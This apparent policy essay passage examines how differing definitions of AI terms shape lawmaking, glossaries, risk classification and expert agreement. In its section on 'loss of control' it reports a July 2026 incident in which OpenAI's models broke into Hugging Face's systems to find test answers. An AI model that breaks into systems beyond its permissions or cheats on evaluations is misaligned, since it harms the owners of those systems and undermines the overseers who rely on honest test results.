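Definitions that compare AI with humans can also cover far more existing technology than lawmakers intend. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, which defined AI as the use of computers to "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, commentators soon noticed that the law technically applied to ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and Nevada had to replace the law. This is the opposite of the error that Krafft and colleagues feared, in which human comparisons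 push policy towards the distant future.

The point that Murdick and colleagues made about national rankings, in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (2020), is easy to see with invented figures:

| Papers published | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics and image recognition | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Language models | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| All of these | 60,000 | 45,000 |

If Country A leads in AI research overall but Country B leads in language models, a minister in Country A could hear from one adviser that the country is ahead and from another that it needs an emergency programme. Both advisers would have counted correctly, but they would be using "AI research" to mean different things.

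Lawmakers often reuse definitions of AI from laws with very different goals, according to an Aspen Digital handbook based partly on interviews with legislative staff. A broad definition is safe in a law that decides who can apply for research grants, since nobody has to apply, but in a law that requires audits it could burden thousands of harmless businesses.

### Disagreement, politics and industry

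A New York City task force is fairly direct evidence that arguments over terms can hold up policy. The city set it up to examine how city agencies used "automated decision systems". The Carnegie Endowment (2022) reports that members could not agree on what the phrase covered, and that one agency complained that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. After 18 months, the task force had narrowed its goal from addressing the city's use of these systems to defining which ones needed oversight.

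Confusion may have been only part of the cause. A broad definition would have exposed more of the agencies' software to scrutiny, so an agency had reason to object to it even if everyone understood the term. Its complaint about spreadsheets could also have been fair. One case is not enough to determine how much each of these factors contributed to the delay.

Politics and business interests explain much of what happened to the 2026 framework. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, says that some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30. Both sides understood the number they were bargaining over. The White House also chose to keep the framework secret, and agreement among researchers about the word "frontier" would not have changed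 that.

Politicians can also create confusion. On 23 September 2026, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* described a proposal by two progressive members of Congress to ban superintelligence. Six days later, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most of their documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. Agencies can now call a program that sorts job applications "super intelligence", and a voter could mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on all AI.

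Trump explained this change by saying that "artificial" was the wrong word for something so powerful, and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the new name as part of an attempt to improve the technology's public image. Researchers' disputes did not cause the change. In November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, would make the term mandatory. That could affect what companies tell their investors, though a binding rule might face a free-speech challenge.

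A large company may welcome a broad definition of safety, and the stricter rules that come with it, because it can afford audits that a small rival cannot. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A smaller company may argue for a narrower definition to protect its profits, but it may also be right that the broad one would do little for safety.

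Expert disagreement probably matters most when officials want to act and need to know which systems to cover, as New York's task force did. In other cases, it may mainly give officials a respectable reason to wait, and reports that record where experts disagree can make that excuse harder to use. Agreement does not guarantee action either. A year after *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* jointly endorsed independent audits, Congress had still not passed a law regulating frontier AI.

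## How people build shared terms or work without them

New York's task force might have made more progress if it had started with an agreed definition of "automated decision system". Several organisations now publish glossaries that could help in such cases. Other people sort risks into shared categories, replace disputed words with tests, agree on policies without agreeing on reasons, or write down exactly where they disagree.

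### Glossaries and standards

The European Union and the United States wrote a joint list of AI terms, the first edition of which defined 65. According to the second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, experts from both sides revised the list after inviting comments for four weeks in autumn 2023 and receiving 34 contributions. They gave most weight to proposals that cited authoritative sources, then amended 24 terms and added 13, including "prompt" and "deep fake".

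The experts took the lack of comments on another 24 terms as evidence of an emerging consensus. But there were only 34 contributions, so the silence could equally mean that few people cared about those terms.

The experts also set aside comments on terms that the first edition had marked "pending" because no law or institution had fixed their meaning. "AI system" seems to have been one of these terms, and the second edition defines it using a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The list therefore mainly records agreements reached elsewhere, and it is least useful for the most disputed terms. Neither "AGI" nor "frontier AI" is among the new or amended terms.

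It is more useful for words that people confuse by accident. It defines "bias" as any difference in how a system treats different groups, and "harmful bias" as bias with negative effects such as unfair outcomes. A program that invites older people for cancer tests more often is biased in the first sense only. An engineer and a civil rights lawyer who both knew these definitions could avoid a pointless argument.

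Engineers also have an international standard for AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989. The best evidence that people use it comes from other glossaries. The EU–US list cites it for "machine learning". *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a Chinese glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, quotes the standard's description of an AI system's life cycle. The Chinese and EU–US definitions of a neural network are also nearly identical, probably because both draw on international standards.

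Definitions of even technical terms, such as "life cycle", can differ in ways that matter. In the standard, the life cycle ends when a system goes out of service, while in the EU–US version it ends with operation and monitoring. If a law required developers to keep safety records "throughout the life cycle", a company that had withdrawn a model could argue that, under the EU–US definition, it no longer had to keep them.

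IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published *Key terms for AI governance* (2023) for people who manage AI inside organisations. The glossary began with 61 terms and had more than 100 by July 2025. IAPP makes sure the glossary covers the concepts in its training and certification, so people who want the certificate have a reason to learn it. This is good evidence that one profession uses the terms, but it does not show that researchers or legislators mean what IAPP means by "artificial general intelligence", which is also in the glossary.

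New glossaries keep appearing, including the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a US commission that advises Congress on China. Each glossary may be clear, but the more there are, the less likely two people are to have read the same one.

### The American and Chinese glossaries

Since 2019, Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the two teams compared the definitions their governments already used instead of seeking a "lowest common denominator" definition of each term. Each side published its own glossary.

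The entries on autonomous weapons show why this is useful. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. This includes weapons that an operator can override. The Chinese glossary quotes a government paper that would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which must have at least five features:

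- They can kill.
- They need no human control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop them after activation.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn and develop in ways that humans cannot predict.

A drone might find and attack tanks by itself but let its operator recall it. It would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not an "unacceptable" one under the Chinese definition. A treaty that used the Chinese definition to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons would permit this drone. It would ban only weapons with all five features in that definition, which few armies would want anyway. Negotiators who compared the glossaries would notice this before they signed.

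The American glossary also shows how much experts in the same country can differ. It defines existential risk as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20 per cent of the world's population or makes at least half of global infrastructure unusable, even temporarily. A computer worm that disabled half the world's infrastructure for a month would meet that definition, but it would not have counted as an existential catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, which required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

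Progress has been slow. At a meeting in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI, so it proposed one.

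Two international groups have their own definitions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the 2025 edition's wording in its summary. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI chose a different definition, according to the Hindustan Times article *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The panel was responding to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a test. The table applies all four definitions to that incident and to an invented case.

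| Source | Loss of control means that | Hugging Face break-in | A terrorist gets instructions for a virus from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| American glossary | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system | Yes, if OpenAI could not oversee the models at the time | No |
| Chinese glossary | The system does not follow human aims, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene | Yes, nobody had told the models to break in | Yes, the glossary lists this kind of misuse |
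| UN panel | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system | Arguably, since stopping the models once does not prove that people can do so reliably | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The system is outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No, people stopped the models | No, the report treats this as malicious use |

These differences could soon affect diplomacy. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese and American presidents agreed in May 2026 to open official talks on AI. If "loss of control" were on the agenda, Chinese officials might come prepared to discuss terrorism and American officials might not. The glossaries could prevent that misunderstanding, though it is unclear whether official negotiators use them.

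Shared terms cannot settle which danger governments should discuss first. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that governments choose terms strategically. In its account, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes American companies essential partners in controlling those risks, while Europe prefers "trustworthy AI" because it has experience regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good" and argues that no small group of countries should monopolise its governance. An accurate translation will not lead a government to give up a term it chose for such reasons.

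### Sorting risks into categories

Researchers can share a classification even if they use different words. If one writer warns of "misuse" and another of "malicious use", a third person can put both warnings in the same category. The AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did this for 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, sorting most of them into 24 subdomains.

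Saeri and colleagues used these 24 categories in their survey, so all 272 experts worked from the same list and descriptions. The Delphi format also let experts correct their answers if they had misunderstood a definition.

The categories still overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as weapons design, that could cause harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The repository puts each risk in whichever category fits it best, so its totals don't show the overlap.

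The survey's finding that no risk came close to a majority depends partly on how the repository divides risks into categories. When experts chose their three greatest concerns, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks and 21.6 per cent included dangerous capabilities. The share who chose at least one of the two could be anywhere from 26.8 per cent, if everyone who chose dangerous capabilities also chose weapons and cyberattacks, to 48.4 per cent, if nobody chose both.

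A classification also cannot show which risks matter most. A subdomain may contain many entries because the risk is serious, or because the subject is popular and many frameworks list it.

### Replacing a word with a test

An operational definition says what measurement or procedure decides whether a term applies. The sentence "AGI will arrive by 2030" has no such procedure, so two people could look at the same AI system in 2030 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true. A version that people could check might read:

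*By 31 December 2030, an AI system on public sale will pass a trial of 100 freelance projects, completing at least 90 of them as well as an experienced freelancer and for no more than the freelancer's fee.*

The forecasters also have to agree on the details of the trial:

1. **The projects.** An organisation that both sides trust draws them at random from desk work that clients advertised in 2026, each needing one to five days.
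2. **The standard.** Three judges compare the AI's work with a freelancer's without knowing which is which. The AI succeeds if at least two judges rate its work as equal or better.
3. **Human help.** Nobody may correct the AI's work or give it more information than the freelancer received.
4. **The result.** The organisation publishes every project and score by March 2031.

Luck still matters. If a system has a chance *p* of succeeding at each project, and the projects are independent, its chance of passing is

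P(at least 90 successes) = Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 90 to 100.

A system with an 85 per cent success rate has about a 10 per cent chance of passing, and one with a 90 per cent success rate has only a 58 per cent chance. With 1,000 projects and a pass mark of 900, the weaker system would almost never pass.

The new sentence is much easier to check, but it doesn't mean quite the same thing as the old one. Freelance projects have clear instructions and end within days, while many jobs involve vague responsibilities that last for years, so a system could pass the trial and still be a poor employee. Someone who thinks AGI must include physical work would also reject the test. The two sides can now agree about what happened in 2030 but may still disagree about whether it was AGI.

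In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) tried to make some of their forecasts concrete. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They named the tests but called the outcome only "possible", so no result would prove them wrong.

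They also agreed that, at the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A footnote compares the AI with a travel agent, who might pick an inconvenient time but would not book a flight to London by accident. "Reliably" still needs to be defined by an error rate, because an AI that books the wrong city once in 500 attempts might be reliable enough for a tourist but not for an airline.

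Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. An AI that beats people at SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software faults, might still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* also describes a gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness, but a smaller one. An operational definition cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the measurement is good.

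### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

People can also agree on what to do without resolving their deeper disagreements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. Judges, for example, may agree about who should win a case while holding different theories of the law. In 1948, countries with very different philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

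People can support the same AI policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Advocates of this approach recommend it when a problem is urgent and experts are unlikely to settle the underlying argument soon. For example, someone concerned with present harms might support a law that restricts the use of AI to manipulate what citizens see and believe, because it would protect people's privacy and independence. Someone concerned with the far future might support the same law because a government could use such tools to make its values permanent.

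The advocates also argue that divided experts lose influence. In 2003 a public quarrel between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley left people with an oversimplified picture of nanotechnology. By contrast, scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to set shared standards for genetic engineering, and their openness informed later public debate. These examples make the argument plausible, but a few chosen cases cannot show how often agreement among experts changes policy.

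The main objection is that such agreements can fail once someone has to settle the details. Suppose Ana fears engineered viruses and Ben fears biased hiring software. Both support a law requiring outside audits of AI companies, and it passes. The regulator has the budget for 1,000 hours of auditing per model.

| Detail | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| What should auditors test? | Whether the model helps people make viruses | Whether it treats job applicants fairly |
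| When? | Before release | After employers start using it |
| Who should see the results? | Only the government, so that terrorists learn nothing | Everyone, so that rejected applicants can sue |

Every answer depends on the reasons Ana and Ben had set aside. Advocates accept that these agreements can be brittle and that the parties may not know in advance where they will break down. They advise people to agree on concrete measures, such as a certificate that requires particular safety tests, because a principle such as "responsible AI" can hide almost any disagreement. This is good advice, but it only moves the argument to an earlier stage, since Ana and Ben would still have to choose the tests.

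Some policies avoid the problem because the same details suit both sides. A whistleblower law can protect both an employee who reports a dangerous model and one who reports a biased model, without weakening the protection for either. Incompletely theorized agreements should therefore last longest when the two sides are not competing for the same money or auditors.

If Ana and Ben stop discussing their reasons as soon as they agree on audits, they may miss another policy that both would have preferred.

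### Putting disagreements in writing

The *International AI Safety Report* handles disagreement by describing the evidence without recommending policies. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to its second edition, from February 2026. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

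Its contributors hold very different views. Kapoor helped write it, and Narayanan and Acemoglu were senior advisers. So were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten human survival. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors differ on some points, and they include a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent any individual's view.

The report describes some of the disagreements directly. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The report also says that progress in AI capabilities by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically. Presenting this range is more honest than giving a single forecast that few contributors believe. But the report's summary omits how many economists hold each view and what evidence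 might change their minds, so a minister could easily pick the more convenient view.

The report also uses a footnote to clarify an ambiguous term. In the report, "systemic risks" means risks from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses. The footnote gives the EU AI Act's meaning, which is risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A note like this may help more than a separate glossary because readers see it where they might be confused.

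The 2026 edition avoided other disagreements by narrowing its scope to risks from the most advanced AI. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. It leaves many of the wider questions to the UN panel, whose preliminary report covers human rights, democracy and culture, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This division of labour is sensible, but it could reinforce the old split between people who study present harms and people who study future catastrophes. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition despite its careful procedure.

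*Common Ground* shows how a smaller group can be more exact. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft after talking to both sides, and the rest of the group revised it until they felt it represented their views. The paper lists 11 points of agreement and explains, sometimes in footnotes, where the two sides differ on them.

Much of the dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* is about whether and how strong AGI will arrive, though their titles seem to contradict each other. Their writers noticed that people use "strong AGI" in different senses, so in a joint essay they defined it as AI that matches the best humans at virtually everything. That definition let them agree that, until strong AGI exists, AI will be a "normal technology" that spreads gradually through the economy. They also agreed that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade,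 its effects will not be normal at all.

That dispute is largely about cause and effect. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think that strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. They accept that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their view would have failed or would no longer be useful.

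Both sides agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, but they admit that this is hard to formalise. Unlike the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who had tried to, they did not list the evidence that would most change each side's mind over the next few years. At the time, the two sides were still working on measurements that could show which of them was right.

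### Which method suits which disagreement

The five methods deal with different parts of a dispute.

| Method | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary or standard | Accidental differences in how people use a word | Disputes over which meaning a law or treaty should use |
| Shared classification | Confusion about which risks people are discussing | Overlaps, and disagreement about which risks matter most |
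| Operational definition | Arguments about whether a forecast came true | Disagreement about whether the test measures the right thing |
| Incompletely theorized agreement | Deadlock over policy between people with different values or forecasts | The values and forecasts themselves, which may return when someone writes the details |
| Open statement of disagreement | False impressions of what each side believes | The factual and causal questions that it identifies, until someone collects evidence |

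None of these methods changes what people value. An incompletely theorized agreement comes closest to dealing with a conflict of values, because it lets people act despite the conflict.

Incompletely theorized agreements and open statements can also conflict. A coalition may hold together because nobody asks its members for their reasons, and publishing those reasons could split it. But *Common Ground* combined the two by endorsing several policies and stating where its writers' reasons for supporting them differed.
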